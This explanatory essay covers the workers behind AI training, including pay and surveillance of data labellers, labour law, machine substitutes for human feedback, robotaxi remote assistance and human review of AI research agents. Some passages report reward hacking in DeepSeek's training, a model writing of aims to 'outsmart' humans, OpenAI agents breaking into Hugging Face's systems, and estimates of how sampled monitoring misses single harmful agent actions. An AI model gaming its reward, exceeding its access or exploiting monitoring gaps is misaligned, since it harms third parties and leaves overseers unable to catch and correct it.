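In October 2026 DiPLab and Reversing.Works published a study of 35 Outlier workers in 12 European countries. DiPLab is a research group that Casilli co-directs in Paris, and Reversing.Works is a team of engineers who take apps apart to see what they do. According to La Nación's account of the study, more than half of the workers were under 30, and nearly all had a degree. They earned an average of €1,214 a month from the platform, with individual earnings ranging from barely €100 to more than €4,000. Many got between 70% and 100% of their income there.

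An average over such a range describes few of the people in it, and it doesn't give an hourly rate. €1,214 would be well above the legal minimum wage in Bulgaria but well below France's. The sample is also tiny compared with the more than 900,000 people Outlier claims to have registered. Outlier says it has paid them over $600 million in total, or about $670 each, so probably few of them live mainly on this income.

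The findings on surveillance rest on better evidence. The 35 workers shared their computers' network traffic, which let the engineers see what the platform collected. The engineers found software that logged keystrokes and mouse movements in enough detail to reconstruct a work session. The privacy group noyb used this research in five complaints to European regulators, covered in Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. In the complaints, noyb counts up to 19 trackers and objects to repeated face checks. Four workers had asked Outlier for copies of their data, and none received an answer.

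Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters (*Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*) that it discloses its practices, needs the tools to prevent fraud and pay people correctly, and records screen activity only when workers switch on a separate tool. The company is disputing whether the tracking is legal more than whether it happens. It is now for regulators to decide whether the workers gave valid consent.

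DiPLab's interviews also revealed bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even a worker who didn't sleep would have just over seven minutes for each task. Such bonuses raise concerns about how carefully workers can judge each task, as well as about the workers' wellbeing.

Outlier sets its rates by what is customary in each country. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found that this has led to a black market in European accounts. Scale AI confirms that location affects pay, so the rate for a task doesn't simply reflect what the answer is worth to the developer.

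The best-known survey of American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. It draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Much of the hardship came from unpaid hours. About two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone on the median wage and hours who waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.75 an hour when the waiting is counted.

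The union behind the survey organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and people with grievances may have been more likely to reply. With 160 respondents, the percentages are rough at best. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. That seems right for insecurity, unpaid time and long chains of contractors, but it doesn't hold for pay. $15 an hour is about twelve times Sama's lowest salary, and lower prices in Nairobi make up only part of the difference.

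### How many workers, and how large a bill

A 2023 World Bank report estimated that between 4.4% and 12.5% of the world's labour force does some online gig work. Reports on data work often cite this as a World Bank count of 150 to 430 million data workers, but the estimate also covers freelance designers, translators and programmers whose work may have nothing to do with AI models. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, for example, applies the same percentages to people who do small data tasks.

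Most online gig workers are probably not data workers. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, a survey of 3,830 people in 15 countries, found that most of them sold skilled professional services, not small tasks. The mix may differ in poorer countries, but the World Bank's range is at best a very loose upper limit on the number of data workers.

Company figures don't give a total either. Outlier's 900,000 and Mercor's five million are the numbers of people in their networks, many of whom do little or no paid work, and one person can belong to both. GIZ speaks of "millions of human workers", and a more precise figure would be hard to defend.

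Spending on human data looks small compared with spending on computing. Mercor's revenue from all model developers combined was about $560 million in the first half of 2026. Total spending on human data must be several times that, because Mercor has large competitors, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, and laboratories also hire some contractors directly. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and development, and spending on computing has grown a good deal since then.

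It is tempting to infer that an input with a small share of the cost doesn't matter much. For small changes this is roughly right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human work makes up 5% of the cost of improving a model and computing makes up 95%. In a competitive market, losing 1% of the human work would then reduce output by about 0.05%. What happens when most of it disappears depends on how well something else can take its place. Let H and C be the amounts of human work and computing, each set to 1 today, and compare two possible worlds:

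good substitutes: output = 0.05 × H + 0.95 × C

poor substitutes: output = 1 / (0.05/H + 0.95/C)

Both formulas give an output of 1 today, and human work earns 5% of the total in both, so we could not distinguish them from today's accounts.

| Human work remaining | Output with good substitutes | Output with poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
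| 1% | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| none | 0.95 | 0 |

Training has features of both cases. If nobody writes a grader for a task and no program or model can supply one, adding computers doesn't help, because they have nothing to train towards. If a model can write a decent grader, little is lost by doing without people. Only experiments that replace people can show which formula better fits a given kind of work.

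If human work is 5% of the cost, doubling its price adds 5% to the total. Doubling what Mercor's contractors earned would have cost about $410 million more over six months, spread over all its clients. The large developers could probably afford that, so the low pay at the bottom of the market needs another explanation. An image annotator in her twenties gave one when she told Fairwork that managers answer complaints by reminding people that many others are willing to take the job.

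Human labelling as a whole can therefore be indispensable while each labeller is easy to replace. Meta could leave Sama even if it still needed labels, because it only had to manage without that one supplier.

### What laws and standards would change

Data workers already have some formal legal protection. Okinyi and Oyange (2026) describe how data workers in Kenya and Nigeria have used the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that their employers had never given them. This helps because people can hardly enforce a contract they have not seen, but it does not improve the contract's terms. Outlier also did not respond to the four workers who requested their data, which suggests that companies can ignore individuals until a regulator steps in.

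The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further. When the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume they are an employee, and the platform will have to prove otherwise. Platforms may not collect data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect any personal data from them when they are not working. A human must make any decision to close an account. The directive covers purely online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides.

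Its value to Outlier's workers depends on whether the platform controls them. Thomas Le Bonniec, who led the DiPLab study, told Reuters that people work "when the platform wants you to". Scale AI responds that contributors know the rate for each task before they accept it, as self-employed people would. Close monitoring and bonuses for speed may count as signs of control, and Eurofound found that more than 40% of the online workers it surveyed faced such intrusive practices. If courts decide that the platform does control its workers, minimum-wage and sick-pay rules would apply. It is less certain that courts would count hours spent at home waiting for tasks as working time. Workers in Nairobi or Ohio gain only if a company finds it easier to run one system everywhere.

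An International Labour Organization convention could reach further. In June 2025, delegates to the organization's annual conference agreed that a new standard on platform work should be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and they scheduled the concluding discussion for June 2026. Adoption alone would not give workers an enforceable right, because a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few. A convention on platform work would also probably not have covered Sama's staff, because they worked in an office under ordinary employment contracts.

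The most important legal question for those workers has been whether they can sue the client, and Kenya's Court of Appeal held that at least the dismissed moderators can. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* quotes the judges as finding Meta's appeal "devoid of merit". The ruling matters more now that Sama is in liquidation, because a worker who wins against Sama may have to wait with its other creditors to be paid. The claims are still unresolved. A week after news of the liquidation, Ngugi (2026) was still asking in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* who is accountable for the harm to moderators' mental health.

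Fairwork warned in 2025, however, that Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court, arguing that the Senate passed it unconstitutionally, after lobbying by technology companies and in response to the case against Meta (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). The government has a reason to attract these companies, since President Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services. But limiting the firms' liability would do nothing about low pay, benching or trauma, and it would weaken one of the few ways workers have been able to hold anyone responsible for them.

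Fairwork's standards are voluntary. They cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with two points for each, and address many of the problems that workers describe. Unlike the EU directive, they include a living wage. Sama is an example of what such a scheme can achieve. The company scored 0 out of 10 when Fairwork first assessed it in 2023, then promised 24 changes and rose to 5. Two years later, Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the promises, and the score fell to 3. Sama did start to pay workers for time in compulsory meetings and wellness sessions, while some American data workers still wait for tasks without pay.

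None of this could protect Sama's workers from the loss of a client. Fairwork even gave Sama credit for matching contract length to project length, which improves on rolling short-term contracts but also ties a worker's job to the client's plans. Fairwork now offers a certificate to companies at the top of the supply chain if they write its standards into their agreements with suppliers. These companies are a better target for pressure, because they set the price and decide when the work ends. They could also agree to a long notice period or pay into a redundancy fund. Vota complains that the development agencies that promoted this kind of work for over a decade never put a price on the risk of losing a client.

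## How far machines have replaced people in training

Sama's labellers lost their jobs because a client left, not because machines replaced them. But machines now do much of the work that annotators used to do. They compare answers, check results, write examples, and in some experiments set the problems that a model practises on. People still contribute in every case, though often much less than before and earlier in the process.

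### Letting a model compare the answers

AI feedback means a model judges answers in place of a person. Anthropic made the idea well known in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. They wanted to train a chatbot to handle harmful requests without paying people to rank thousands of harmful answers.

In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer using one of 16 written principles, and then to rewrite the answer. They trained the model to imitate the rewrites. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model estimated which one better fitted a given principle. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80%, the pair counted as an 80–20 preference, much as if eight out of ten annotators had chosen A. The rest of the training worked like RLHF.

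People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts. They also made all the comparisons for helpfulness, because Bai and colleagues used AI feedback only for harmlessness.

Some developers have since used models to make the helpfulness comparisons too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on two reasoning models, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. A judge model compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek shuffled their order because such judges tend to favour one position. It averaged the four verdicts and kept the pair only if the difference was large enough. This produced 66,000 pairs for training a reward model, without any human comparisons. The questions came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share them. The judge relied on about a page of instructions on what makes an answer helpful, relevant and concise, and on what it had already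 learned from human text.

DeepSeek also found that when it trained the language model for longer on the reward model's scores, the language model learned to score well without answering well, which researchers call reward hacking. The company therefore used those scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

### Scores that a program can compute

A verifiable reward is a training score that comes from a check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, so it needs no judge. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known demonstration of what training with such scores can achieve. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without demonstrations or preference comparisons.

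The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format, and training made the higher-scoring answers more probable. Nobody showed the model how to reason, and the score did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers in total. A person grading one answer a minute would need more than 40 years of full-time work to get through them.

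The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong mathematics students in American schools, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%.) The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its own steps and tried other approaches.

This run used no annotators, but it relied on a great deal of earlier human work. The starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek lists roughly 80,000 questions with checkable answers for this kind of training, many from exams and programming contests. A model wrote the tests for some programming problems, but DeepSeek then checked those tests against solutions that contestants had already submitted, keeping the ones that accepted correct programs and caught wrong ones.

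In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says the starting model may already have had the correct answer among its 15 or so most likely guesses, in which case reinforcement learning only had to move it to the top. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, so some of the reasoning may have come from systems that human annotators had trained. The jump in the AIME score is strong evidence that a program can replace human feedback in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that a model can learn to reason without human examples.

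R1-Zero was also awkward to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the public version, R1, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model then produced more examples in that style, and people checked them. After training on a few thousand such examples, the model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 71.7%, while its AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the fall to the small number of examples, and later training raised the AIME score to 79.8%. The temporary fall fits Silver and Sutton's suspicion that human examples can hold a system back, at least in mathematics. But the examples also taught the model how to write for a reader, which the automatic check had not.

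The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now often fine-tune models with verifiable rewards. It attributes part of the method's success to the choice of tasks that have such rewards.

### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to supply questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that input too by having one model both set and solve problems.

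To set a problem, the model writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program and records the output. The system discards any program that crashes or gives a different output when run again. The model then attempts problems in which the output, the input or the program is missing. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the model may have to work out that an input of 4 gives 9, find an input that gives 9, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 3 and 4 gives 9. Python checks each answer.

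The model also gets a reward for setting problems of the right difficulty. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then

reward for the problem = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25. Problems that it never solves or always solves earn nothing. The formula automates the search for tasks at which a model sometimes succeeds, which builders of training environments do by hand.

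Zhao and colleagues started the system with one program, which returned its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion parameters then improved its average over mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated questions.

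The method worked less well with a weaker starting model. The score of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 when it trained on human-curated mathematics problems. In another test, Zhao and colleagues had the model set problems without training it to set better ones. Its score was only 1.4 points lower than with the full method, which suggests that much of its skill at inventing problems came from pretraining.

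"Absolute zero" therefore describes only the data for this last phase. People wrote most of what the starting model had read, built Python, chose the three kinds of problem and banned software packages that could do damage. Zhao and colleagues also saw a reason to keep people watching systems of this kind when the Llama version wrote, in the middle of its reasoning, that the aim was to "outsmart" both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. One such passage is poor evidence that a model has that goal.

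More recent work extends the idea from single problems to whole training environments. *Agent World Model*, a 2026 paper by Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues, generates working, database-backed programs in which agents can practise using software tools. Human engineers and experts have been building such environments for the laboratories.

### What a thousand dollars buys

Code can't check most tasks, so developers who want to spend less on people often buy synthetic examples and AI feedback. Earlier comparisons usually used equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, which ignores the main attraction of synthetic data, its lower price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic data bought with equal budgets.

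The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. For the synthetic pairs, a small Llama-based model played a persona from a public list, invented a conversation or a post, and wrote two replies. A larger model, Qwen 3, then voted 32 times on which reply was better, and the majority vote became the label.

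A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a human example cost $1.30, a figure they derived from a 2022 project in which Anthropic paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for roughly 40,000 examples. The table shows how many synthetic pairs or human examples each of three budgets would buy at these prices.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
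|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | about 1.3 million (not tested) | about 670,000 (not tested) |

At these prices, a human comparison on helpfulness has to improve the model about 127 times as much as a synthetic one to be worth the money. Writing the synthetic helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while labelling them cost $1,053 because of the 32 votes. With a single vote, a pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been less reliable.

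Banerjee and colleagues measured quality by win rate, how often a judge model rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

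The better human data improved the models slowly, but they kept improving with more of it. With $13,000 of this data, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. On summarization, no model matched its best synthetic result. Llama, for instance, reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. A small amount of human data even made Qwen worse at summarization. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, and recovered only after about 6,000, which cost $7,800.

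The matched budgets were a hard test for human data because they bought only 76 to 769 examples. Banerjee and colleagues say this is too few to train on meaningfully, so they added the $13,000 level. They did not train a model on $13,000 of synthetic data alone, although the early plateau suggests that this would have helped little. The experiment is therefore good evidence that crowd workers' comparisons are poor value on a small budget, but weaker evidence about which kind of data is better when a laboratory can afford plenty of both.

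The scoring is another reason for caution. Two of the researchers checked the judge model on 50 comparisons for each task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. On summaries, however, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The judge was also instructed to rank any summary longer than the original post below a shorter, tidy one, even if the shorter one covered somewhat less. That may have counted against the models with human training data, whose summaries were more than twice as long on average. A judge model may also favour the kind of answer that another judge model picked for the training set.

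The price of a human comparison is also an estimate. The pattern held at every price tested between $1.00 and $1.60, but these are crowd workers' rates. A comparison that takes a contractor ten minutes at $50 an hour costs more than $8. The quality of human data also varies. One dataset treated the higher-scoring of two Reddit comments as the preferred one, and training on it made all three models worse at giving helpful answers. Models improved steadily with budget when trained on the dataset whose annotators had followed written guidelines.

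The synthetic price of a cent or two covers only the cost of running the models. It leaves out the human judgement they reuse, which somebody else has already paid for. The generator and the judge had both learned from human text before the experiment began. The generator also saw a sample conversation from one of Anthropic's human datasets as a guide to style, and the researchers filtered its output to match the lengths of the human examples. Banerjee and colleagues add that larger models, or a stronger generator, might give different results.

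### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on earlier models' output, generation after generation, gradually lose information about the original data. They called this model collapse. It is a risk for developers who might train each new model entirely on the last one's output because synthetic data is so cheap.

Much of the loss comes from sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new documents. The probability that none mentions the bird is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, it learns nothing about the bird, and neither do later models trained the same way. Common subjects survive, so the text becomes more uniform. Each model also makes mistakes, which the next one learns as if they were facts.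 In one of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of differently coloured jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a simple statistical model to compare replacing the old data in every generation with adding the new data to it. With replacement, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it was ten times as large as after the first. With accumulation, it never exceeded about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations followed.

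Developers can therefore use a lot of synthetic text safely if they keep the human text and add to it. Checking the model's answers also helps. In R1-Zero and Absolute Zero, a program checks whether answers are correct, so training doesn't reinforce a wrong answer just because an earlier model produced it. Checks don't make the output varied, though. Banerjee and colleagues' generator kept using a few stock openings whatever persona it was playing, and they threw away about half of its output, partly because of this. They suspect their synthetic data stopped helping so early because it all came from one small generator and one judge.

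Keeping human data in the mix protects later generations of models, but it doesn't guarantee a better model now. Banerjee and colleagues also trained models on mixtures that cost $13,000 each, with 95% to 99% spent on human examples. For helpfulness, the 95% split buys 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic pairs. Models trained on the mixtures usually did worse than those trained on the better source alone, and several did worse than those trained on either source alone.

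Synthetic data can also enlarge a small human dataset. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 human preference pairs. A language model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and they made slightly altered copies of those lists while keeping the annotators' verdicts. A reward model trained on the larger set did better than one trained on extra pairs that a language model had written and labelled, and generating the copies was 18 times as fast. The method still depends on human judgement, because every copy's verdict comes from a person and the paper's theory requires the original set to be larger than some minimum.

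### Where people are still needed

DeepSeek left written mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. It also reports that it could not build a dependable reward for writing. For tasks like these, it had people write or correct the training examples and kept the reinforcement learning short.

Some of these gaps will probably close. A program can already check formal proofs, as one did for AlphaProof, but DeepSeek lacked a check for proofs in ordinary prose. For other tasks, a check covers only part of what matters, as unit tests do for code. Some tasks produce results too late to train on, such as drafting a contract that nobody disputes for ten years. In others, success depends on what one particular person wanted.

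Where rules cannot check an answer, researchers usually have another model judge it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) notes that the early imitations of R1-Zero all dealt with mathematics and code, and that work on other subjects mostly used a model as judge. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) combines checks with model judgement. It gives a pass or fail where a reference answer exists, and elsewhere a score based only on the question and the answer. Such a score extends training to more subjects, but it brings back the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek had avoided by relying on rules.

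All these substitutes were available by 2025, yet Mercor earned more in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Both can be true because substitutes can greatly reduce the human time per scored answer without reducing the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company used to pay people to compare 100,000 pairs of answers at three minutes each, which took 5,000 hours. It now pays experts to write 500 tasks with graders at ten hours each, which also takes 5,000 hours, but a program or a judge model can apply those graders to millions of attempts. Developers also drop tasks that a model has mastered, so they soon need 500 more.

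That is evidence that human labour is moving to harder tasks, at least for experts. There is less evidence about crowd workers. The prices Banerjee and colleagues give are a strong reason for developers to stop buying simple comparisons, but Anthropic still hired crowd workers to make them for Claude Opus 5. Mercor may have grown partly by taking business from its rivals. No public figures show how many hours people spend on each kind of data work across the industry, so outsiders can't tell whether total hours are rising or falling.

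How far machines have replaced people also depends on who counts as a worker. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the people whose web pages are used in pretraining, and none of the substitutes in this section has removed their contribution.

Experts may not keep their current role either. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, models wrote good rubrics from a reference answer. If they can do the same in other fields, experts will only have to write the answers, and models can turn them into rubrics for grading. Demand for experts would then depend on how often models need an answer they cannot yet write themselves.

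## The people who direct, run and check AI systems in use

Annotators and experts do most of their work before a model's release. Once a system is in use, other people give it tasks, help it when it gets stuck and check what it has done. A company may need one such person for every machine or one for thousands, depending on how often somebody has to step in and how long each intervention takes.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

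A robotaxi has no driver, but the company that runs it keeps staff in an office to help it. The industry calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance. A remote assistant sends the vehicle information or a suggestion, while software in the vehicle controls the steering and brakes. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares the assistant to a dispatcher who advises a human driver.

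Aurora was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote assistants. Waymo described its process in its own reply. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a request to an available assistant trained for that kind of request. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually settles the question before the assistant replies. If it doesn't, the assistant typically answers within seconds, for example by suggesting a path round an obstacle. The software accepts or rejects the suggestion, and the assistant moves on to a request from another car. Some requests simply ask the assistant to check whether a car is clean. A team of senior staff deals with collisions and the police.

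Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, whereas a conventional taxi company needs a driver in every car on the road. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 300 employees on 40-hour weeks. The fleet provides about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride takes up less than two minutes of an assistant's shift on average, including time spent waiting for requests. Waymo also needs mechanics, cleaners and electricians, as well as the power plants and chip factories that any AI system depends on.

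The figure of 43 is only an average, because some of the cars are parked at any given moment. Waymo treats its working ratio of assistants to vehicles as a trade secret and would not give it to Markey. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies also refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would mean little, since the software resolves most of them alone. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo did not answer.

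The companies say that their vehicles are safe without remote assistants. If nobody replies to one of Aurora's trucks, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. But this interrupts the delivery, so the service can depend on people even if safety does not. For example, Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if the assistants have too much to do.

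All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software can therefore act on an assistant's mistake, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

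Remote driving needs many more people, because an operator can steer only one machine at a time. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a stuck car, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Household robots may rely more on remote control. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that a company operator could steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. These sessions can also serve as training demonstrations, so the robot may need operators less as it learns.

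### Who leads the research

People in AI research have to decide which questions are worth pursuing as well as help with the work, whereas remote assistants rarely have to consider the purpose of a ride. The laboratories have begun to measure how much of the deciding and the helping people still do.

Anthropic published an index of this kind in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where a system identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task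 under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which it rated with its own models, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. The index also measures a share of the work, not its importance, and the most important decisions could be in the other 74%.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it credited much of the speed-up to AI. But according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid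 Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Chan and Huamani list some of METR's caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, as McCandlish acknowledges, so other researchers can check only part of the reasoning.

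The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents and two human researchers worked on the same alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's imperfect labels. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to those labels, and the people recovered 23%. The result shows what agents can do when grading is automatic, but two people and one problem are weak evidence about alignment researchers in general. People had also chosen the problem and the way to score it, which is often the hardest part of alignment research.

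OpenAI's figures show more directly how much help its systems need. In September it announced an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so if the system succeeded at 60% of the tasks in that range, for example, it would have completed fewer than 30% of them unaided.

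These figures are self-reported, like Anthropic's index, and they don't show what the people who intervened contributed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that an intervention rate does not distinguish a researcher who understands the code from one who sees a bad result and tells the system to try again.

AI agents still work mostly in short stretches without human help, at least in everyday programming. The Decoder reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a time without human intervention. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months before.

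### How many reviewers the agents need

When an agent leads a task, the person's job is mainly to supervise and approve. A rough formula gives the number of people this takes:

reviewers at work = agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review / 60

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Suppose that each takes two actions an hour that are worth a person's attention, that people review 1% of these, and that a review takes five minutes. That makes 600 reviews an hour, enough to keep 50 reviewers busy at all times. Reviewing all of these actions would keep 5,000 busy. Because agents work around the clock, the company would have to employ about 210 people at 40 hours a week to review 1% of the actions, and about 21,000 to review them all.

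Two actions per agent per hour is low if every decision counts as an action. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour. At that rate, reviewing 1% of decisions would occupy about 1,100 people at any time, and reviewing all of them would occupy about 112,000.

Anthropic has software do nearly all the checking of its AI agents. One monitor screens every action before the agent takes it. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that this monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that another monitor examines records afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000. Mint adds that about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week go to further automated review,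 and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach people. Ten people could handle those cases even if each took a full working day.

The monitoring software has therefore cut the number of people needed from thousands to perhaps ten. But those people see only what the software passes on to them, so the 50 cases won't show them what it missed.

Reviewing a small random sample of actions as well can reveal harmful behaviour that agents repeat, but it will nearly always miss a single disastrous act. If people read 1% of all actions, a harmful action that happens once has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If agents do the same harmful thing 100 times, the chance that reviewers see at least one instance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

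People may also find out late what their agents have done. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* links the incident to OpenAI's decision to pause some training. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. At the average pace of Anthropic's agents, a single agent makes about 7,500 decisions in a week.

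### What happened to review when output doubled

Programming shows what companies do when people can't keep up. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law. The law concerns a process in which only some of the steps get faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the steps that became faster, and s is how many times faster they became. Suppose that writing code took 70% of the time and reviewing it took 30%. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 2.7 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the process would be at most 3.3 times as fast. A company that wants a larger speedup has to hire reviewers, automate the reviewing or do less of it.

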